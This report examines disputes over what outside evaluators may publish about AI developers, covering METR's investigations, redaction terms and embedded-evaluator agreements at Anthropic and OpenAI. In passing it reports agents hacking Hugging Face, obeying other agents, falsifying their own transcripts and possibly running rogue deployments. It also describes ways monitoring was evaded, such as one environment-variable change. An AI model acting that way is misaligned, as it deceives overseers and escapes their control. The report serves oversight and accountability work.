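# Independent arbiters for disputes over publishing AI evaluation findings

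## What is disputed when evaluation findings are published, and what an arbiter would decide

In third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), an outside organisation examines a company's AI systems or the way the company builds and supervises them. The company, called the developer, supplies access and much of the information. The outside organisation, called the evaluator, runs tests, reads documents, interviews staff and then usually publishes its findings, meaning its results and conclusions as distinct from the evidence behind them. That evidence often includes the developer's confidential information, so the two have to agree on what may be published, and sometimes they cannot. Some proposals would send such disagreements to an arbiter, a third party with the power to decide what may be published.

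The problem became more serious in 2026. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested models remotely. In March, a staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use the term "embedded assessment" for this arrangement, in which outsiders get employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. They warn that evaluators on site come across more sensitive material, some of it by accident. By October, Reuters reported, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with evaluators over control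 of what the evaluators could publish.

### From draft to publication

Disputes over a report are often partly settled before it is written, when the developer and evaluator sign terms on access, confidential information and publication. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. In the Hugging Face investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, except a high-level description of the scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues recommend tighter limits, under which the developer could ask for the removal of only defined kinds of sensitive information and the evaluator would keep editorial control over the final wording, emphasis and conclusions.

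The evaluator then drafts its findings, normally giving the developer a full private account before the public one. Missing evidence can delay this stage. METR and Redwood had planned two days at OpenAI. In early drafts they pointed out gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, in mid-August.

Next the developer reads the draft for factual errors and confidential content. Charnock and colleagues would put a time limit on this step. Without one, a slow reviewer can delay a report as much as a hostile one. The review can also lead to changes beyond correcting errors. After OpenAI's feedback, METR made corrections and also edited structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Unlike a redaction, a change of emphasis isn't visible in the published report, so readers cannot tell whether it favored the developer.

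Once the errors are dealt with, the developer marks what it wants removed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, has published its procedure for this. Developers see the report in advance and may identify confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results to hide poor performance. SecureBio does not name anyone to settle the dispute if it thinks a marked passage is not confidential.

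The developer and the evaluator negotiate over what the report will include. They may replace a figure with a range, paraphrase an extract, or agree on wording to show that something has been left out. Longer reports take longer to negotiate because they contain more supporting evidence to dispute. Nothing in the process forces the talks to end, and delay rarely hurts both sides equally. A developer that has already released its model can wait, while the evaluator's findings become outdated.

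Finally, the evaluator publishes the report, perhaps with a reply from the developer. It is good practice to include a materiality statement, in which the evaluator says whether the redactions affect its conclusions or the reader's ability to judge them. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings even at this stage, so that the public would learn only the purpose and dates of the engagement. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let that company suppress the reports that matter most. Charnock and colleagues end their paper by calling for guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

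### Four kinds of dispute

People who quarrel over a draft may be quarrelling about truth, sensitivity, timing or access, and each calls for a different remedy.

The first kind of dispute is over whether a finding is true. For example, an evaluator might write that a monitoring system missed a third of the harmful actions in a test, and the developer might reply that the test was unrepresentative. The parties can handle this without an arbiter by publishing the claim and the objection side by side. They can also agree in advance on what counts as proof. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo Research's terms for its work at OpenAI. Under those terms, Apollo may not publish what employees told it unless OpenAI attests (formally confirms) that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain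 how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Disputes over whether a passage is too sensitive to publish are harder to settle. Both sides may accept that the passage is true, but the developer objects that publishing it would do damage. They can't settle this by publishing both views, because that would mean publishing the disputed passage, and no later ruling could undo the disclosure. An arbiter makes the most sense for this kind of dispute.

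In a dispute about timing, the two sides agree that a passage may be published but disagree about when, typically because it describes a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems, work under settled rules on whom to tell and when. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that AI has no equivalent. A flaw in a model's interface also affects every business that has built a product on that interface, and it is unclear which of them the finder should warn. As a result, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), many researchers report nothing, or tell a single developer and leave the other affected firms unaware.

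Disputes about access start earlier, when the evaluator does not get the time, data or model versions it needs. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (January 2026) found that evaluators often work with limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if access and resources fall short.

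An arbiter of publication would hear sensitivity disputes in full. It would also hear timing disputes, since delay is a milder form of refusal, and could order that a passage be withheld until a fix is ready or a fixed date arrives, whichever comes first. It should not rule on whether a finding is scientifically correct, because it could mistakenly suppress a correct result and a published rebuttal is enough. Nor could it remedy a lack of access, because it rules on text, and an evaluator who never saw the data has no text to submit. It should, however, hear a dispute over the sentence telling readers what the evaluator did not get, because a developer who wants that sentence removed is disputing publication. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators, asks that evaluators be transparent about the nature of their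 access and the terms of their work.

An arbiter would have to work out what an objection is really about, because a developer that fails to show that a paragraph is wrong may then claim that it is confidential.

### The material at issue

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed allowing developers to redact security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged and third-party confidential information, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable.

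Security-sensitive detail is anything that would help an attacker, such as how a developer configures the sandbox that confines its agents or which checks its safeguards run. Some of it comes from the evaluator. A biology test can produce text that is itself dangerous, and SecureBio withholds such material on its own initiative, using a list of topics that models should refuse or consulting academics, civil society and governments. Even specialists have not settled how much to withhold. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recorded this as an open question after a meeting on evaluation practice, because describing a method openly can also help others reproduce a worrying capability.

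Trade secrets include a model's design, training method, training data and procedure for generating answers. To explain why these are valuable, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements, to which new designs contribute, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who learns of such an improvement from an evaluator's report gets it without having to develop it.

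Third-party material belongs to someone else, such as a supplier or another company involved in an incident. Legally privileged material is mainly confidential exchanges with lawyers, but companies also fear that any other internal document might be used in court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They use it to show how an outside examiner's work can become evidence against the company that gave the examiner access.

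That leaves results that are merely embarrassing. Amodei's proposal, SecureBio's procedure and Apollo's terms all rule out embarrassment as a ground for redaction, so a developer that wants to redact such a result will give another reason. The arbiter would then decide whether that reason applies to the passage.

Often a developer has a valid reason to withhold a passage that also embarrasses it. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads as it runs) relabelled the traffic of internal agents so that it bypassed monitoring. Until Anthropic fixed the flaw, a description of it would have shown readers how to evade oversight. The description also revealed something about how the monitoring works and showed that a safeguard was weaker than it looked. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that arguments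 and redactions result when intellectual property overlaps with facts relevant to risk.

Bucknall and colleagues define P as the information a developer wants to keep private and R as the information an evaluator requires, so a privacy problem exists whenever the two overlap (P ∩ R ≠ ∅). They were writing about access, but the idea also applies to publication if R is what a reader needs to judge the report's conclusions. Only redactions inside the overlap deprive the reader of something needed, and a materiality statement is the evaluator's word on whether the developer made any. Lucas Sato of METR gave an unusually specific account of this sort for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. He wrote that the missing material was detail from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context on an interim report, and that none of it affected the conclusions.

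Separating a finding from its evidence can reduce the overlap. An evaluator might report that a trivial change defeated the monitor without saying which change. Readers then have to trust that the change was trivial, which may not be enough. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), states that readers need enough detail about the method to check whether a test measures what the evaluator claims and whether the result holds elsewhere.

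Evaluators also need to keep some information confidential. If the questions in a private test set leak, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and the test loses its value. An arbiter might therefore hear a dispute in which the evaluator wants the questions redacted and the developer, unhappy with its score, wants them published.

### Why neither side should judge alone

The developer knows best what is secret, but it also has the most to gain from keeping a bad finding unpublished. Publication can lead to lawsuits and lost customers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI may be heading for very large stock market listings. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company earns credit by submitting to credible scrutiny. That is a fair argument for inviting evaluators in but a weaker one for publishing a single damaging paragraph, because the company has already earned credit for the invitation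 and few outsiders will notice if the paragraph is missing.

Letting the evaluator decide would remove that temptation, but an outsider may not know what competitors have already worked out, or whether an attacker could combine one harmless-looking detail with another. SecureBio's handling of biological hazards shows that the evaluator is sometimes the better judge of danger, though it is unlikely to judge another firm's trade secrets as well as that firm does.

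An evaluator also depends on being invited back. METR said that it worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes the same point less kindly with an invented evaluator who fears he won't be invited again if his report is anything short of glowing. In his view, AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure. Conflict-of-interest rules can forbid payment for a favourable result, but there is no act to prohibit when a developer simply doesn't invite an evaluator back. An evaluator with full editorial control on paper may still give in to this pressure, and the same fear could stop it from taking a dispute to an arbiter.

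### Third parties who could step in

Several kinds of outsider might help, and two questions tell them apart: can they see the unredacted text, and can they bind the parties?

| Role | Sees the unredacted text? | Binds the parties? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | Yes | Yes, on what may appear |
| Mediator | As far as the parties choose to show it | No; helps them agree |
| Output checker | Yes, for each result that researchers want to release | Yes, but judges disclosure risk alone |
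| Observer | Yes, or most of it | No; can report publicly on how the parties behaved |
| Regulator | If the law entitles it to, or the parties send it | Yes, within its legal powers |

The output checker is the role most easily confused with an arbiter. Output checkers review everything before it leaves a secure environment, which is a controlled system where outsiders analyse sensitive material. They can block a result but do not consider how much the public needs it, whereas an arbiter has to weigh that need against the harm of release.

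Regulators can compel a company to act, but this doesn't settle what an evaluator may publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, in particularly serious cases, an evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The company might then fix the flaw, but the public report would be no more detailed than before.

An arbiter therefore needs both powers. Without the first, it could not read the disputed passage and would have to rely on the developer's description of it. But letting the arbiter read the passage reveals the secret to one more organisation, which the developer must trust to keep it.

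## Two METR reports redacted without an arbiter

METR published two reports in 2026 that relied on AI companies' confidential information: the May Frontier Risk Report, which assessed four companies, and the August investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Neither report had an arbiter to settle disagreements between METR and the companies about the text. OpenAI could strike almost anything non-public from the August report, while none of the four companies had a right to approve the Frontier Risk Report. Readers of both reports still have to take METR's word for some of the content.

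### The terms at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, started work at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July, the day they reached an agreement with the company. According to METR, the agreement limited them to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, dates OpenAI chose. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

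These limits shaped the report before anyone redacted it. If the investigators may not ask a question, the draft contains no answer for a developer to remove or an arbiter to restore.

OpenAI had a broad right to redact, but the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers about each cut. METR also stated on the cover that, except where the report noted otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This gave METR some leverage. If OpenAI had insisted on removing something important and rejected every description of the gap, METR could have changed the cover statement to warn readers that something was missing, though not what.

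### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI gave intellectual property as the reason for most of the cuts that METR marked. Some of the cuts matter much more to the reader than others.

| Missing from the report | What readers get instead |
|---|---|
| Verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, beyond a limit of thirty | Paraphrases, set in curly brackets |
| Some context on how OpenAI trained and used the main model involved | A note that OpenAI removed it |
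| Some figures on the volume of data | A footnote, and general descriptions such as "many millions of tokens" |
| Parts of some agents' names | A placeholder |
| Details of how METR handled interruptions in the agents' runs | Footnotes and a sentence saying that the details are missing |
| Search terms naming outside services not yet publicly linked to the incident | A footnote in which METR says it left them out |

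The limit on extracts matters most to anyone who wants to check METR's account of why the agents acted as they did. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of it. In the public version, METR quoted the thirty it considered most important and paraphrased others, with angle brackets around the parts it wasn't sure it had understood. It left out at least one passage because it was too unsure of the meaning to paraphrase it. Readers could have judged the ambiguity for themselves if they had seen the original.

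The cut about the main model removed context about a system readers already knew very little about. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of this model, which OpenAI had built for research and did not intend to release. METR could not run it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. One researcher pointed out that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why they took instructions from each other, but METR had no mandate to investigate it. Outsiders can't tell whether the missing context is relevant to that explanation.

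The redaction about interruptions did less damage. Some agents' working environments had reset during the incident and wiped part of the record, so METR estimated how much activity was missing. Its first calculation gave 7.5%. METR thought this was too high and published an estimate of 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers can't check the correction. But METR openly described a second method, in which it took 100 messages that agents had sent each other and looked for the exact action that produced each one. It found 93 of those actions, which is consistent with a small loss.

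### Transcripts that arrived late

The missing data was a bigger problem than any of these redactions. The investigators began their first visit with about 80 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI then added about 200 more and a full copy of the agents' message board, which arrived late on the last day. In the draft it submitted on 1 August, METR warned that it could not support confident conclusions. Two days later, METR sent OpenAI a list of the data that would allow such conclusions, and offered to proceed without it as long as the report described what was missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without the data because assembling it would take substantial extra time.

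After the second visit, METR submitted a longer draft in which it said that the transcripts it had probably covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. METR now estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. METR learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which became one of the report's main findings.

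METR submitted six versions of the report between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI sent back comments or redactions four times. The last set came on 24 August, two days before publication.

### The cuts METR made itself

METR admits in a footnote that it worried about deterring developers, both because its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and because it does not want to discourage them from volunteering information about serious incidents. The second reason also serves the public. OpenAI was under no obligation to let METR in, and if a harsh report persuaded the next company to refuse access, the public would learn less overall. But this reasoning means that readers of the current report may get a milder account so that companies will keep allowing such reports.

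Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, described the same pressure to Reuters. She said that without agreed standards, AI companies can control the access evaluators depend on, which gives the companies leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for access.

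Readers cannot measure how much METR's worry affected the August report, because METR doesn't list the judgement calls it influenced and has published only the final version. The earlier drafts would not settle the question either. The text changed between versions because new data arrived, OpenAI corrected mistakes, and METR adjusted its emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. A sentence that became milder in mid-August might have done so for any of these reasons, and the authors may not always know which.

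The cover statement is only about what OpenAI redacted, so it does not help here. It would still be true if METR had decided not to write a paragraph, or had dropped one before OpenAI could object. It also depends on METR's view of what was "important", which METR formed under the same pressure. METR's assurance that it stands by its substantive conclusions deserves some credence, since few organisations would volunteer such a footnote. But the assurance leaves open whether the report could have made those conclusions more prominent or included others.

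Mother Jones reported that OpenAI later named METR as one of four outside assessors. That doesn't settle the question either, because a company might invite an evaluator back for doing good work or for writing a lenient report.

Charnock and colleagues discuss several protections against softened findings. Evaluators could rotate staff between reviews, or make them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. Developers could promise not to sue over good-faith work. These measures would reduce the influence of friendships, career hopes and fear of lawsuits, but they would do little about the worry in METR's footnote, because a new team from METR would want the next invitation as much as the old one did.

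### The Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report came out of a pilot in which METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models themselves. All four also answered a detailed questionnaire that METR had designed. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, adds that METR prepared a private report for each company.

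METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down.

The companies let METR publish without their approval. Charnock and colleagues point out that the report lacks some supporting context and does not mark every omission. A company may have no veto over a report and still be entitled to confidentiality for particular things it disclosed. But when an omission is unmarked, readers can't tell whether a company asked for it or METR made it unprompted.

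Supporting context can change what a result means. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, a METR researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so it thought current models would find the same feat very hard. METR published both the attacks and this qualification. Anthropic's monitoring would have looked feeble if METR had reported only the attacks, or sound if it had reported only the qualification. Readers who don't know where context is missing can't tell which results it might change.

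Better access made this problem worse in one respect, because readers got a firmer conclusion that rested on more evidence they could not see. METR says the breadth and depth of the project let it put bounds on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed.

There may have been a good reason not to mark every omission. In a report on four companies, a gap next to one company's name could reveal that the company has a particular weakness or an unusual method. A general notice that some context is missing avoids this, but gives critics no specific passage to ask about.

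### What an arbiter could have changed

In the Hugging Face investigation, an arbiter could have ruled on any cut that METR contested. METR doesn't describe a cut that it fought and lost, so it is unclear how many there were. The limit of thirty extracts would have been an obvious one to dispute. OpenAI would have had to explain why releasing more would be harmful. If the reason was that competitors learn more from a larger sample, some limit makes sense, and the arbiter could only have asked whether thirty was too low. If the harm came from details in particular extracts, the arbiter could have reviewed the rest and released the harmless ones.

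The arbiter would have had less reason to restore the calculation about interruptions, since METR had supported the result by another route. The context about the main model would have been the hardest to rule on. The arbiter would have had to read it, judge whether it helped explain the agents' behaviour, and consider whether a vaguer description would tell readers enough. OpenAI's final redactions came two days before publication, so the arbiter would have had to rule on any dispute over them very quickly, or METR would have had to postpone the report.

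An arbiter's ruling on the text could not have supplied the missing transcripts. If an arbiter had settled every disagreement over the 1 August draft in METR's favour, the public would have received an unredacted report based on a small part of the evidence, with nothing about agents successfully falsifying their transcripts. OpenAI provided the fuller data because METR wrote down what it lacked. An arbiter could have helped indirectly by guaranteeing that such warnings stay in, since a developer that knows it can't delete a warning about missing data has more reason to provide the data.

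An arbiter also could not have ruled on the cuts that METR made to avoid conflict, because there would have been a dispute only if METR had written a passage and then refused to remove it. An arbiter with access to all six versions could have listed what disappeared between them and asked why, which might have exposed some late softening. But METR wrote every version knowing that OpenAI would read it, so comparing them would not reveal any caution it felt from the start.

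The Frontier Risk Report would have given an arbiter less to overrule, since no company could veto it. A dispute would have arisen only if METR wanted to publish something that a company claimed was confidential. An arbiter might have been more useful for reviewing the unmarked omissions. METR could have listed them privately for the arbiter, who could have told readers whether any affected the conclusions, without revealing which company each one concerned. This is a wider role than deciding what may be published, but the assurance would have come from someone who did not need the companies to invite them back. The arbiter would still have depended on METR to list every omission, including any made to spare a company embarrassment.

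## Who has the last word in the 2026 agreements with embedded evaluators

After the Hugging Face investigation, Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements under which evaluators would work inside the companies for weeks or months. Under most of the terms they have announced, the evaluator decides what it concludes, and the developer decides whether confidential details supporting that conclusion can be published. If they still disagree about a detail, it is left out, and the evaluator can usually tell readers about the omission. The reported terms don't provide for an outsider to settle the disagreement, though the contracts may contain unannounced clauses.

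### What the two companies promised in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps to its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's own long reports are not enough because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

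Embedded evaluators have only the rights in their contracts. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an authority that can give the bank orders.

Under his terms, evaluators would publish without editorial control by Anthropic. The company could remove sensitive information but, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports, not findings that were merely unfavourable. His terms give four permitted grounds for removal, from security to the confidences of third parties, but leave open who decides whether a ground applies. Suppose an evaluator wants to publish the share of agent activity that Anthropic's monitors miss, and Anthropic calls the figure commercially sensitive. Both sides accept the rule but disagree about whether it covers this figure. Because Anthropic has the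 power to remove it, its view prevails unless the contract says otherwise. Commercial sensitivity is also the easiest ground to apply too broadly, because almost any bad result could drive customers away.

OpenAI agreed a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". According to Reuters, it said that developers and assessors should settle scope and access before testing starts, and that assessors should control their findings while developers protect sensitive information. This was a change from 2025, when OpenAI answered in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* that evaluators needed prior approval to publish results from pre-release testing. It also had the final say on which of their material went into its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models.

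### What evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard and checklist for independent evaluations, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters of the standard. The forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 applied similar ideas to embedded work, and more than 200 people have signed it.

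The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to release both findings and evidence. A developer could request redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. These grounds are narrower than Amodei's in some ways, because they leave out legal privilege and cover intellectual property rather than everything commercially sensitive.

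The letter does not specify who decides whether an interest is critical, or what happens to a disputed passage after the deadline. If the evaluator may then publish the passage, the developer has to persuade the evaluator before the deadline. If the passage stays out, the deadline only makes the developer's refusal come sooner.

The signatories also ask for conditions that would strengthen an evaluator's position in a dispute: protection from retaliatory lawsuits, funding that continues after an unflattering report, and prompt, unfiltered communication with company boards. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious or unresolved concerns to a board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They are writing about safety concerns, but a redaction that hides a serious flaw could raise one. Such a body could overrule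 managers who want to hide a problem, but it would still be part of the developer's own governance, so an evaluator that lost there would not have had a neutral hearing.

Editorial control also helps only if the evaluator wants to use it. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator who hopes to join the developer might accept a cut that a more independent colleague would contest, and readers of the report would have no reason to suspect this.

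### The October negotiations

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Those measures would reduce leaks without affecting the report, while editorial control could also let the companies change the evaluator's conclusions.

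Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators with whom it had already worked controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Neither reply directly contradicts the anonymous sources. Anthropic was describing its current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, and one source agreed that some of these talks had progressed by 8 October. OpenAI denied only that it sought approval of the full text, so it could still be seeking strong control over parts of it.

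Anthropic kept more control over reports by new evaluator firms. It told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve these reports while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. Anthropic therefore has the last word on the whole report. New firms are probably more likely to misread a test or reveal a secret by accident, but Anthropic could respond to misreadings in comments and redact secrets, so neither risk explains why it needs to approve the conclusions.

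Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, may fall under this rule. In September, Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator but said the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still being worked out. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

On 15 October, Anthropic set out a system with three levels, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

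| Level | What the evaluator gets | Who decides if they still disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Access for a narrow investigation | Anthropic, which must approve publication |
| Second | More information | Anthropic on redactions; the evaluator on everything else |
| Third (METR) | Employee-like access for six staff | Much the same as at the second level |

SecureBio's place at the first level fits poorly with its own procedure, which gives developers no authority to remove results to hide poor performance. Anthropic's approval right would let the company hold back the entire review. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

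METR's terms are the most generous of those reported. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, but may not reveal what they hid. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the categories. Reuters describes the same areas as off limits to METR. If METR never sees most of this material, it will rarely have to argue about publishing it, and the harder disputes will be over what it learns from the material it can see.

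Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what METR's embedded team is doing. The team presumably could not show a disputed passage to one of them for a second opinion, let alone to an outside arbiter, without Anthropic's permission.

These arrangements remain voluntary. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of AI legislation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in September, calls for independent evaluation but does not set out how to conduct it.

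### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. thezvi, who quotes the announcements at length, thinks the evaluators are good choices but that the access falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

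| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what the public will learn |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The assessment covers one run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
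| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

Transluce cannot publish results about OpenAI's internal models, however harmless they are, which settles a whole class of disputes in advance. This rule is easy to apply and gives OpenAI certainty, but it could also keep serious findings private, since some of the most important risks may first appear in models that OpenAI has not released. The question of who has the last word is less pressing for Goodfire, because its work is mainly a service to OpenAI's researchers. METR will choose its own priorities within the selected run, but it and OpenAI still have to agree on the scope of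 a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. The first is on whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. The second is on what evaluations and internal use reveal about such behaviour, and whether OpenAI could detect it. Each report will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

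Before Apollo drafts a report, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch story, adds that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it was unfavourable. Once Apollo has written a report, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

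The word "request" could mean that Apollo is free to refuse, but UA.News reports that OpenAI will be able to limit the evidence Apollo publishes in support of its conclusions. If so, Apollo could report that training had rewarded deception and warn that readers could not check the finding, but OpenAI could remove every example. Critics would then be unable to test Apollo's interpretation of the examples, and engineers at other companies could not study them to avoid the same mistake.

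### What employees tell Apollo

Statements by OpenAI's staff fall under the attestation rule. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to attest to this and Apollo has no system logs to prove it, the statement is left out of the report, and readers learn only that OpenAI declined and how that affected Apollo's conclusions.

There is a good case for some rule like this, because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, and a company should not have hearsay published as a finding. But OpenAI might decline because the statement is false, because nobody there can confirm it, or because it is true and damaging, and readers would see the same refusal in each case. An arbiter who ruled only on confidentiality could not help, because the dispute would be about whether the statement was true. Apollo's best protection is access to records that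 let it establish the point without OpenAI's confirmation.

The rule also covers only what Apollo learns, and OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that interviews with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for giving statements about what they learn informally.

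An engineer might still hesitate to talk to Apollo. thezvi notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. He thinks the dismissals could discourage others from talking, whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them. The report would not show that an employee had stayed silent, because Apollo can disclose a refused attestation only if someone first tells it something worth attesting.

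### Substitutes for an arbiter

These agreements include several ways to tell readers about a dispute without settling it. The simplest is to mark each redaction so that readers know where something is missing, though even this is not universal. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its agents between 21 July and 11 August, and found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact the summary and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

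A materiality statement adds the evaluator's view of how much a gap matters. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions lets it make such a statement. At Anthropic, METR also has the right to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. This is a separate right because an evaluator can think a redaction is damaging but fair. If OpenAI removed the details of an unfixed security hole, Apollo might say that readers could no longer judge how serious the hole was, and still agree that OpenAI had no choice. METR can tell readers which redactions it accepts and which it thinks are an abuse. Apollo's reported terms do not clearly let it do the same.

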